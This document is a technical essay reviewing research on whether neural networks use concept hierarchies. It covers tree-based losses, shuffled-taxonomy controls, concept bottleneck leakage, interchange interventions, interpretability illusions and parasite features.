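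Strong versions of both methods made mistakes less severe but more frequent. On photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological taxonomy, a flat network was wrong 44.0% of the time, and the closest common ancestor of the wrong and right answers was 2.43 levels up on average. Soft labels with β = 10 lowered that average to 2.10 levels but raised the error rate to 55.5%. With β = 30, the average fell only to 2.35 levels and the error rate stayed at 44.0%.

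Neither loss requires the network to compute a parent category, because both depend only on the output probabilities. Each loss therefore has the same value for both four-class networks, although only one of them computes an animal score. Training might still produce one kind more often than the other.

### True trees and random trees

Bertinetto and colleagues also repeated their experiments with randomised hierarchies, and the networks did much worse on the hierarchical measures. However, these measures used the random tree that the network had trained on, so the result mainly shows that a random tree is harder to learn. Part of the gap would exist without any tree training, since an ordinary classifier already tends to confuse classes that are close together in the true tree but not in a random one.

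The ordinary error rate, which doesn't depend on a tree, was lower with the random hierarchy in several settings. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a hierarchy that reflects how things look stops the network from exploiting convenient correlations. A simpler explanation may be that the sensible tree sets a weaker target for separating the classes that a network is most likely to confuse. In the soft-label example, the target odds of cat against dog are e², or about 7 to 1, but they are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, if the tree pairs cat with car instead. The weighted loss has a similar effect because it discounts the choices at the bottom of the tree.

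Random trees can also do well in other settings. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition*, Flores Garcia, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise new instruments from a few recordings. Their method averages the embeddings of an instrument's recordings to make a prototype and gives a new recording the label of the nearest prototype. The prototype for a family, such as plucked strings, is the average of its members' prototypes. During training, the loss also penalises choosing the wrong family.

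One study compared an expert tree of musical instruments, based on how they produce sound, with ten random trees made by swapping instruments. The best random tree matched the expert tree on F1, a measure of classification performance that ignores the hierarchy. The worst random tree scored significantly lower than a model trained without a tree. Picking the best of ten after seeing the scores favors the random trees, but the result still shows that one good F1 score is weak evidence for a particular tree.

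The expert tree did much better on the severity of mistakes. This measure is partly circular, because Flores Garcia and colleagues scored each network on the tree it was trained on, and scored the network without a tree on the expert one. Training a network to keep its mistakes close together in a tree gives it an advantage when the score uses that tree. The networks trained on the expert tree and the best random tree both had this advantage, so comparing them is more informative. The comparison suggests that the network couldn't extend the random groups to instruments it hadn't trained on.

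### When the wrong tree does harm

The choice of tree mattered much more in He, Liu and Han (2025), in *SEAL*. Their networks have to sort photographs into classes when only half of the classes have any labelled examples. During training, the labelled pictures also have broader labels from existing taxonomies, such as a bird's family and order. The researchers then replaced half or all of the broader labels with random ones. These are the percentages of pictures that the networks put in the right specific class:

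| | No hierarchy | True labels | Half random | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 60.3 | 66.2 | 51.2 | 30.3 |
| Cars | 53.8 | 65.3 | 48.5 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft | 54.2 | 62.0 | 40.7 | 33.2 |

This score ignores the broader labels, so it isn't circular. It is good evidence that a hierarchy's content can matter and that extra levels alone don't produce the improvement. Random labels were probably more harmful here than in Bertinetto and colleagues' experiments because half the classes had no labels of their own to correct a misleading hierarchy.

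SEAL also makes the broad and specific predictions agree, and adjusts how strongly training separates pictures based on how similar they are. Without these two components, adding the true labels lowered accuracy from its level with no hierarchy to 57.0% on birds and 52.8% on aircraft.

Two quite different trees also worked about equally well. He and colleagues grouped the cars by type, such as SUV or coupe, in one tree and by brand in the other. An Audi SUV belongs with a BMW SUV in the first tree and with an Audi coupe in the second. Starting from DINOv2, they reached 77.7% accuracy with types and 77.1% with brands, compared with 71.5% for a standard method without a hierarchy. Both trees contain useful information about cars, so a tree can improve accuracy without being the only correct one.

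After training, He and colleagues discard the classifiers for the broader levels and keep only the one for specific classes. The network may have learned features that distinguish bird families, but it doesn't predict a family and then use that prediction to identify the specific class.

### A shuffled taxonomy of birds

In *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, Shi (2026) used a proper shuffled hierarchy. Shi trained a small network to rearrange DINOv2's features so that pictures of related birds would be close together. The test birds came from classes and parent groups absent from training, but their broader groups were present.

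The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if every matching picture ranks ahead of every non-matching one. A picture counts as a match at a higher level only if it doesn't also match at a lower one.

| Training labels | Same class | Same parent group | Same broad group | Average of the two group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 0.672 | 0.190 | 0.423 | 0.307 |
| True taxonomy | 0.546 | 0.241 | 0.539 | 0.390 |
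| Shuffled taxonomy | 0.587 | 0.156 | 0.288 | 0.222 |

The network trained on the true taxonomy beat the one trained on the shuffled taxonomy by 0.168 on the average of the group scores. This comparison is also partly circular, because both networks were tested against the true taxonomy and only one had trained on it. The parent-group score is the least affected because those groups were new, and the network trained on the true taxonomy still led by 0.085 on that score.

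The two networks also trained for very different lengths of time. Shi chose each duration on separate data, which gave 119 passes for the true taxonomy and 2 for the shuffled one. The comparison used only one shuffle, and another might have done better or worse. Shi therefore treats the result as a test of whether the labels match the target taxonomy, not as an exact estimate of the effect.

Learning the true taxonomy made the network worse at finding pictures of the same class, lowering its score from 0.672 to 0.546. Bertinetto and colleagues saw a similar trade-off. If the network had already organised birds by this taxonomy, training on it should have reduced its performance less. DINOv2 itself stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment can show only how well a small network can rearrange DINOv2's features, not how DINOv2 computes them.

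### Predicting concepts before the label

A concept bottleneck model has a stronger constraint than a special loss. Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, describe the standard design as

ŷ = p(q(x))

The concept encoder, q, turns a picture x into scores for named concepts. The classifier, p, then predicts the label ŷ from those scores alone. For example, the encoder might give high scores to "white body", "flat yellow bill" and "orange legs", and the classifier might then predict "duck". If the score for the bill is too low, a person can correct it and see whether the label changes.

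This design guarantees that the label depends on the picture only through the concept scores. But the scores can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the only concepts are "fur" and "paws", which every cat and dog has. Correct yes-or-no answers would be the same for both animals, but the encoder could still give "fur" a score of 0.99 for cats and 0.97 for dogs. If the classifier scores cat as 100 × (fur − 0.98) and dog as 0, cat gets 1 on pictures of cats and −1 on pictures of dogs, so the classifier is always right. The stated reason for the label, that the animal has fur and paws, omits the small difference in the fur score that determined it.

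Leakage is especially a problem for a hierarchy because an "animal" score that varies slightly between cats and dogs already contains the information needed to tell them apart. The model would then appear to narrow its choice from animal to cat, even though it had separated cats from dogs before it reached the lower level.

### A lattice of concepts

Most concept bottleneck models predict all their concepts at one layer. Vemuri and colleagues spread the concepts over several layers, with general concepts earlier and specific ones later. They get the order from a formal concept lattice, which pairs each group of classes with all the attributes its members share. Dogs, cats and tigers share "animal" and "vertebrate", while cats and tigers also share "feline". Groups can overlap, so a concept may have several parents.

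The method assigns each level of the lattice to a block of layers by clustering the network's activations at each block and counting how many classes fall into a typical cluster. It matches levels that have large groups to blocks whose clusters mix many classes. Each chosen block gets its own concept encoder and classifier.

The earlier classifiers affect the later ones because the model multiplies each class's score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that class's score at the previous level. Suppose the last classifier gives car a score of 8 and cat a score of 6, but the multipliers from the previous level are 0.1 for car and 0.9 for cat. The final scores are 0.8 and 5.4, so the model chooses cat. Unlike the tree losses, this design uses a broader prediction to calculate the answer. Training without the multiplication lowered accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 91.9%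 to 88.2%.

Vemuri and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model with low training loss will rarely bring back a class that an earlier level has ruled out. They compare this with random groups that don't nest, where such reversals are common. But the proof relies only on the nesting, which a shuffled hierarchy would also have. The theorem therefore supports consistency between levels whether or not the groups make sense.

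### Testing for leakage

GPT-4 produced an alternative hierarchy from the same table of classes and attributes. To compare leakage, Vemuri and colleagues switched off a random 1% of the attributes in each trained model and measured accuracy again. (AwA2 is a collection of animal photographs.)

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet, 100 classes | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, all attributes | 91.9 | 92.1 | 79.5 |
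| Lattice, 1% switched off | 60.6 | 91.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4 hierarchy, all attributes | 91.5 | 92.7 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4 hierarchy, 1% switched off | 89.2 | 92.3 | 76.2 |

The paper interprets the small drops for the GPT-4 hierarchy as a sign of significant leakage, because if a model does just as well without some of its concepts, the information must be reaching the classifier in another way. On two of the collections, the lattice model clearly depended more on the missing attributes.

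But a small drop can also occur without leakage, when the concepts are redundant. If a model recognises cats by fur, paws and whiskers, it may still recognise them with "whiskers" switched off, because the other two are enough. A large drop doesn't rule out leakage either. In the example with only fur and paws, switching off "fur" would destroy the model's ability to separate cats from dogs, because all the leaked information was in that score. A better test would check whether the scores contain information about the class that the correct yes-or-no answers don't.

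The results for AwA2, the only one of the three collections whose attributes come from experts, are another reason for caution. Both models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy there when attributes were missing, so by the researchers' criterion the lattice model would have serious leakage on this collection too. With no attributes missing, the two hierarchies gave nearly the same accuracy on all three collections, so accuracy gives little reason to call either one the right hierarchy.

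### When software switches off the children

In most concept bottleneck models, a person can switch off "animal" and leave "dog" active. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) avoids this contradiction with a rule that switches off a concept's descendants when the concept is switched off.

Their method uses an existing vision-language model whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space. Volume in this curved space grows exponentially with distance, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Each concept has a cone-shaped region, and more general concepts have wider cones. A concept counts as a descendant of another if its embedding falls inside the other's cone. A picture activates a concept if its embedding falls inside a slightly adjusted version of the concept's cone, and the activation is stronger near the cone's centre. A simple classifier predicts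 the label from all the activations.

The rule makes corrections more effective. In a simulation where a user removed concepts that weren't in the picture, it turned wrong predictions into right ones for 19% more pictures than an ordinary concept bottleneck did. This isn't evidence that the network uses "animal" to compute "dog", because the method calculates the two activations separately, both from the same picture embedding. They are linked only because the researchers' software sets one to zero when a person sets the other to zero.

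Anyone could add a similar rule to the flat four-class network, which has no animal score. A rule labelled "animal" could set the cat and dog scores to zero, and the effect would look much like setting A to zero in the second network. A rule that set the cat and car scores to zero would work just as well.

The activations also break the hierarchy quite often without any intervention. Uyterlinde and colleagues measured how often a parent was active when its child was. On a collection of scenes, this ranged from 84% with the loosest threshold for activation to 17% with the strictest. On ImageNet it ranged from 75% to 33%. An ordinary concept bottleneck with equally sparse activations did worse at every threshold, so the method does improve consistency. Still, if the network computed each child from its parent, it would be hard to explain why a child is active when its parent isn't. Even perfect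 consistency would not show the order of computation, just as it doesn't for autoencoder features that fire together.

### Recognising the class first

In a concept bottleneck, researchers know how the label follows from the concept scores because they designed that step. The layers that produce the scores are an ordinary network, and training only rewards them for the right scores. These layers could detect "wings" from the sky behind a bird, or compute "animal" from "cat" and "dog" instead of the other way round.

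The labels in Vemuri and colleagues' experiments make the second possibility quite plausible. Attributes are assigned to classes, so every picture of a zebra has the same list. If that list includes "tail", even a photograph showing only the head is labelled "tail". A network that reported only what was visible would sometimes be wrong by these labels, while one that recognised the zebra first and then looked up its attributes would get every concept right. The second network's explanation would present the attributes as the basis for the classification, even though the layers below had already identified the zebra.

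Placing general concepts at earlier blocks makes this harder, because those blocks may not yet be able to recognise the class. It also changes what the blocks represent. Vemuri and colleagues traced the cluster containing black swans through their model and found a mixture of classes at the first block, things associated with water at the second, birds at the third and only black swans at the last. In an ordinary concept bottleneck, the cluster stayed mixed until the final block. So training can give a network's layers the order of a hierarchy, from broad groups to narrow ones. But the clusters don't show that the last block uses the "bird" group to identify black swans, since it could rely on other information that the third block passes on.

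## Changing the parent concept inside the model

To find out whether a network uses "bird" to identify a black swan, researchers can change the activity that seems to stand for "bird" and see how the answer changes. The simplest change is to remove that activity, which Li and colleagues do in one of their measures of a concept's faithfulness. In another, they increase the concept very slightly. But a large effect shows only that the activity matters to the output, while a hierarchy also implies what the effect should be. If "animal" is a step towards "cat", replacing it with "vehicle" should make the network choose a vehicle.

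### Swapping activity between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this kind of test with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum in one part, and then adds z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on 4, 5 and 6, records the activity of that part, and puts the recording into the run on 1, 2 and 3, a replacement called an interchange intervention. If the part holds x + y, the network should now add 4 + 5 to the original 3 and output 12.

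But an output of 12 would be weak evidence, because the other two groupings also predict it. If the part held y + z, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, and if it held x + z, the output would be 4 + 2 + 6. Using 4, 6 and 9 as the second input would distinguish the groupings, because the output would be 13 for x + y, 16 for y + z and 15 for x + z.

Geiger and colleagues require a match for every pair of inputs. If every pair matches, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the network's details but correctly predicts the effects of changing its own intermediate quantities. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

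Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task with a tree-shaped solution, although the tree was made of phrases rather than concepts. Given two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", a model had to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One solution compares matching phrases first, such as the two objects, and then combines the results. The researchers swapped activity between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap matched the tree's prediction. For almost every phrase, they found sets of significant size in a model based on BERT, an older Google language model, which got 88% of the test right. The sets were much smaller in a model that got 46% right.

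The researchers counted a set of swaps only if at least one should have changed the answer. Without this rule, a part of the network that does nothing would pass whenever the tree predicts no change. Probes found the relation between the two object phrases in almost every place tested, but swaps worked in only a few.

### Animal or vehicle first, then the class

The same test suits a concept tree. Suppose a third four-class network computes two category scores, using the averages that Wan and colleagues' method gives to parent nodes:

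- animal = 2 × fur + 2 × paws
- vehicle = 1.5 × metal + 2 × windows + 0.5 × wings

Cat is then animal + face, and dog is animal − face. Car is vehicle + b and plane is vehicle − b, where b is 0.5 × metal − 1.5 × wings. The class scores match the flat network's on every picture.

The clear cat photograph has an animal score of 4 and a vehicle score of 0. A car with 1 for metal and windows has an animal score of 0 and a vehicle score of 3.5. The experimenter runs the model on the cat and replaces both category scores with those from another photograph.

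| Source of the category scores | cat | dog | car | plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat itself | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| a car | 1 | −1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Swapping in the car's category scores makes the network choose a vehicle, but not a particular one, because the scores don't contain that information. Swapping in the dog's category scores changes nothing. The dog test can detect whether too much was swapped. If the experimenter had replaced all the network's activity, the car would have produced "car", which could be mistaken for success, but the dog would have produced "dog", which would reveal the mistake.

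A network can fail this test and still compute a parent category. The second network has an animal quantity, A, but no vehicle score. Replacing A with its value for the car, 0, leaves cat's score at 1 and the car and plane scores at 0, so the network still answers "cat".

The part that seems to hold "animal or vehicle" might really hold "sky or ground". To tell these apart, the experimenter needs source pictures that the two groupings treat differently. Take the classes cat, bird, car and plane, with the cat and the car photographed on the ground and the other two in the sky. If the network identifies each class by combining both distinctions, swapping one of them into the cat photograph should give these answers:

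| Source picture | If the part holds animal or vehicle | If the part holds sky or ground |
|---|---|---|
| bird | cat | bird |
| car | car | cat |
| plane | car | bird |

Unusual pictures also help show which concept the part holds. A picture of a plane on a runway should still turn the cat into a car if the part holds "vehicle", but should change nothing if it holds "ground".

### Ruling out other explanations

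A real network may store a concept as a direction, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how to swap activity along just that direction. If v is a direction of length 1, h is the activity for the cat and h′ is the activity for the car, the new activity is

h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was. Several directions together make up a subspace, which the experimenter can swap in the same way.

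Swapping a large subspace may disturb the answer regardless of what the subspace represents. The experimenter should therefore also swap random subspaces of the same size, which shouldn't turn cats into vehicles. But if the original subspace came from a search for directions that change the answer, it can easily outperform random ones. A stricter control is to run the same search for a shuffled hierarchy, such as one that pairs cat with car and dog with plane.

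In the third network, swapping scores works much better with the real categories than with the shuffled pairs. Suppose a photograph of a plane has a value of 1 for metal, windows and wings. The experimenter replaces the cat's average score for each shuffled pair with the plane's, keeping the differences within pairs. According to the shuffled tree, this should change the network's answer from cat to dog or plane, but cat and dog tie at 4, with plane at 1 and car at −1. Using the plane's scores for the real categories puts both vehicles at 4 and cat at 1.

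When the animal score falls, dog should fall along with cat. The odds between two unrelated classes, such as violin and umbrella, should stay the same. If a bus supplies the category scores instead of a car, the effect should be much the same, since both are vehicles.

Passing all these checks still wouldn't show that a network decides on the category first. The flat network never computes animal and vehicle scores, but it gives exactly the same results as the third network if the experimenter changes its embedding along the directions that correspond to those scores.

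To test whether a network works in sequence, we have to look at its later layers. Changing the category in an early layer should change the later activity that distinguishes cats from dogs, but changing that later activity should not change the category. Even the third network doesn't work in sequence by this test, because it gets face and b directly from the picture. It only adds the category to other quantities, as Saxe and colleagues' linear networks do.

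### Moving Paris to Germany

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues changed parent concepts inside four open language models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen. They fitted linear maps from one layer's activity for a child, such as "Osaka", to a later layer's activity for its parent, "Japan". Each map covered one level of one hierarchy and was fitted on eight examples. They then ran each map backwards to find a direction for every parent in the earlier layer, where the model represents the child.

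They then tested whether the directions could identify a child's parent, choosing the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activity. They also tried to change the parent by subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one's. In the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they would replace France's direction with Germany's at the word "Paris" and count a success if Germany became more probable than France.

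These are the shares of successful cases for Llama 3.1 8B. The last row uses a simpler direction for each parent, the average activity of its children.

| | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Intervention | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Intervention with averages | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

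Sakata and colleagues tested the maps on branches they hadn't used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so the maps are unlikely to have merely memorised pairs of places. However, they chose the layers and map size that gave the best average of the two scores, which may have made both scores a little too high.

The gap between decoding and intervention doesn't measure the share of parents that the model represents but doesn't use, because the two scores aren't on the same scale. Decoding has to pick one parent from several, while the intervention only has to reverse the order of two. Reversing them is still not trivial, since the researchers kept only relations that the model had answered correctly, so the old parent normally starts ahead. A change can also fail because it is too weak. In one example, Hank Aaron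 became a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player when the target was tennis player.

Moving maps between subjects gives better evidence that a model can hold information without using it. A map fitted on one kind of hierarchy often identified parents fairly well in another, but interventions with it worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of subjects. The same directions could thus reveal the parent without influencing the answer much. Interventions also lagged far behind decoding in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models. On organisms that all four had classified correctly, decoding was right in 80% of cases but interventions succeeded in only 12%. The researchers suggest that this model's answers may depend on something that linear maps can't capture.

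The decoded parents don't always form a consistent chain. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps correctly placed the dolphin among cetaceans, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but at the next level up they placed it among fish instead of mammals. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia at the next level. Each level has its own map, so the answers don't have to agree.

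The dolphin error probably comes from the map, because the researchers kept only relations that the model answered correctly in a multiple-choice test. Perhaps the map relied on something that cetaceans and fish have in common, such as living in water. Anyone who read the chain as the model's own classification would blame the model for a mistake it probably didn't make.

The interventions also can't show the order of steps, because the researchers changed every layer at once. A more basic limit is that they asked the model for the parent, usually by listing several options and telling it to pick the best higher-level label. So a direction that only made the model more likely to write "Germany" would have counted as a success. The wording of the prompt also affected success. For Llama 3.2 3B, success with places rose from 0.62 with a list of options to 0.83 with unfinished sentences like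 the one about Paris.

Making the same change and asking a different question would test whether the model uses the parent for anything else. If the model works out the language of Paris from its country, then replacing France with Germany should change "French" to "German". If it has stored the language of Paris directly, the answer should stay the same. Similarly, moving the dolphin from mammals to fish should make the model say that it breathes with gills only if the model uses the category to answer.

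### The state containing Dallas

Researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They used a simpler stand-in for parts of the model to break its activity into features, then traced how these influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

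They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. Here the containing category is an intermediate step, because Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with California changes the answer as predicted.

This is the clearest support in this area for the mechanism claim, but it doesn't cover a whole concept tree. Dallas is part of Texas, not a kind of Texas, and the question asks about the state. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the model didn't rely on Texas alone. A model that uses Texas when a question requires it might not use "animal" when it labels a photograph of a cat.

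The researchers grouped the "Texas" features by hand after looking at what activated them. The intervention partly tests this grouping, since a random collection of features would be unlikely to turn Austin into Sacramento. But a somewhat different group might have worked as well, so the result is stronger evidence that the model uses a step involving Texas than that the researchers chose exactly the right features.

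### Directions that only seem to carry a concept

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It requires one direction that differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and another that can change the output but is the same for all the inputs.

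Suppose the first number in a network's activity is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, but later layers don't use it. The second number is 0 for every ordinary photograph, so a cat's activity is (1, 0) and a car's is (−1, 0). The network tells animals from vehicles by other means, but a positive second number would shift its output towards animals and a negative one would shift it towards vehicles.

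The direction halfway between the two is v = (0.71, 0.71). Its dot product with the activity is 0.71 for the cat and −0.71 for the car. Swapping along v turns the cat's activity into (0, −1), and the network chooses a vehicle. In this swap, the first number supplies the information about what the source picture shows, and the change in the second number produces the matching answer. Neither number plays this role when the network runs normally.

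Wu and colleagues wrote a reply, and Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a swap isn't necessarily misleading just because it involves a direction that later layers ignore. If a network represents animals as (1, 1) and vehicles as (−1, −1), the halfway direction is still the right one to swap, even if later layers use only the second number.

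The two cases are easy to tell apart in this small example by swapping only the second number. The genuine representation becomes (1, −1), and the network predicts a vehicle. In the misleading case, the second number is 0 in both photographs, so the swap does nothing.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that the problem isn't limited to directions the model ignores. They tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" would lead to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" to "are". A competent model of English should not work this way. But in Pythia-1B, a small open language model, they found a swap that made the model strongly favour the verbs expected under this rule. The swap linked a direction that separates men from women to one that controls the number of the verb. They call the result a parasite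 feature.

They needed only a rotation of the activity followed by a linear change to two of the resulting numbers. Rotations alone had weaker effects, but the researchers prove that they can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. An intervention is therefore not trustworthy just because it uses linear maps.

A parasite feature can also look sensible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. The researchers found a swap in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to control this carried one, lowering an answer such as 91 to 81. Yet removing the two directions involved only reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The model might have compensated for the loss, but the result suggests that it doesn't normally depend on these directions.

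The researchers also mapped how the model's output changed as they moved its activity along the two directions. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controlled the verb, singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produced plural ones. In the parasitic cases, the ordinary inputs all lay in a neutral region between the two outcomes. The same map would be useful for a concept tree, where cats should already lie in the region that produces animal outputs, and cars in the region that produces vehicle outputs, before any swap.

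### When every tree fits

Linear maps at least limit what a search can find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network if they allow any reversible map between the network's activity and the quantities in the algorithm. The network must solve the task and be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Different inputs must also produce different activity at every layer, and each layer must be able to produce every output.

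This is because such a map can act as a lookup table. Each input leaves its own distinct activity, so the map can distinguish which two inputs are involved in a swap and produce new activity that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. An unrestricted map could therefore fit a concept tree that pairs {cat, car} and {dog, plane} as perfectly as one that separates animals from vehicles.

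Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They gave models a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the task was to name the person who receives it. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. With an eight-layer network as the map, the effects of swaps matched this algorithm almost perfectly in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, even when its weights were random. The model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A near-perfect score therefore didn't show that the model used the algorithm, or even that it could do the task.

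Linear maps followed the model's performance more closely as it learned. They still sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they had partly learned the task on their own. Restricting a search to linear maps also risks missing concepts that a network stores nonlinearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store concepts this way, although Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

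Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map makes every swap give the result the algorithm predicts, because the map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. They give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If the child has learned a general method, and not one that works only for the shapes and faces in the original test, it should also work for arrows.

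The theorem doesn't cover new cases, and the lookup maps in the naming task had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not seen in training. A similar test for a concept tree would use cats, dogs, cars and planes to find the animal and vehicle directions, then try those directions on horses and buses. Directions found with a shuffled tree should do worse on the new classes, even if they fit the original four perfectly.

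New cases also help show what a swap changes in the flat network. If the swap changed "animal", activity taken from a goldfish would have the same effect as activity taken from a dog. It doesn't, so "fur and paws" is the better description.

Another test uses the network's mistakes and doesn't require changing the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard, following earlier philosophers, hold that a part of a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. If a network uses "animal or vehicle" to choose a class, then when it mistakes a cat for a car, the part that encodes the category should often indicate "vehicle" too. If that part still clearly indicates "animal", the network must have reached "car" in some other way.
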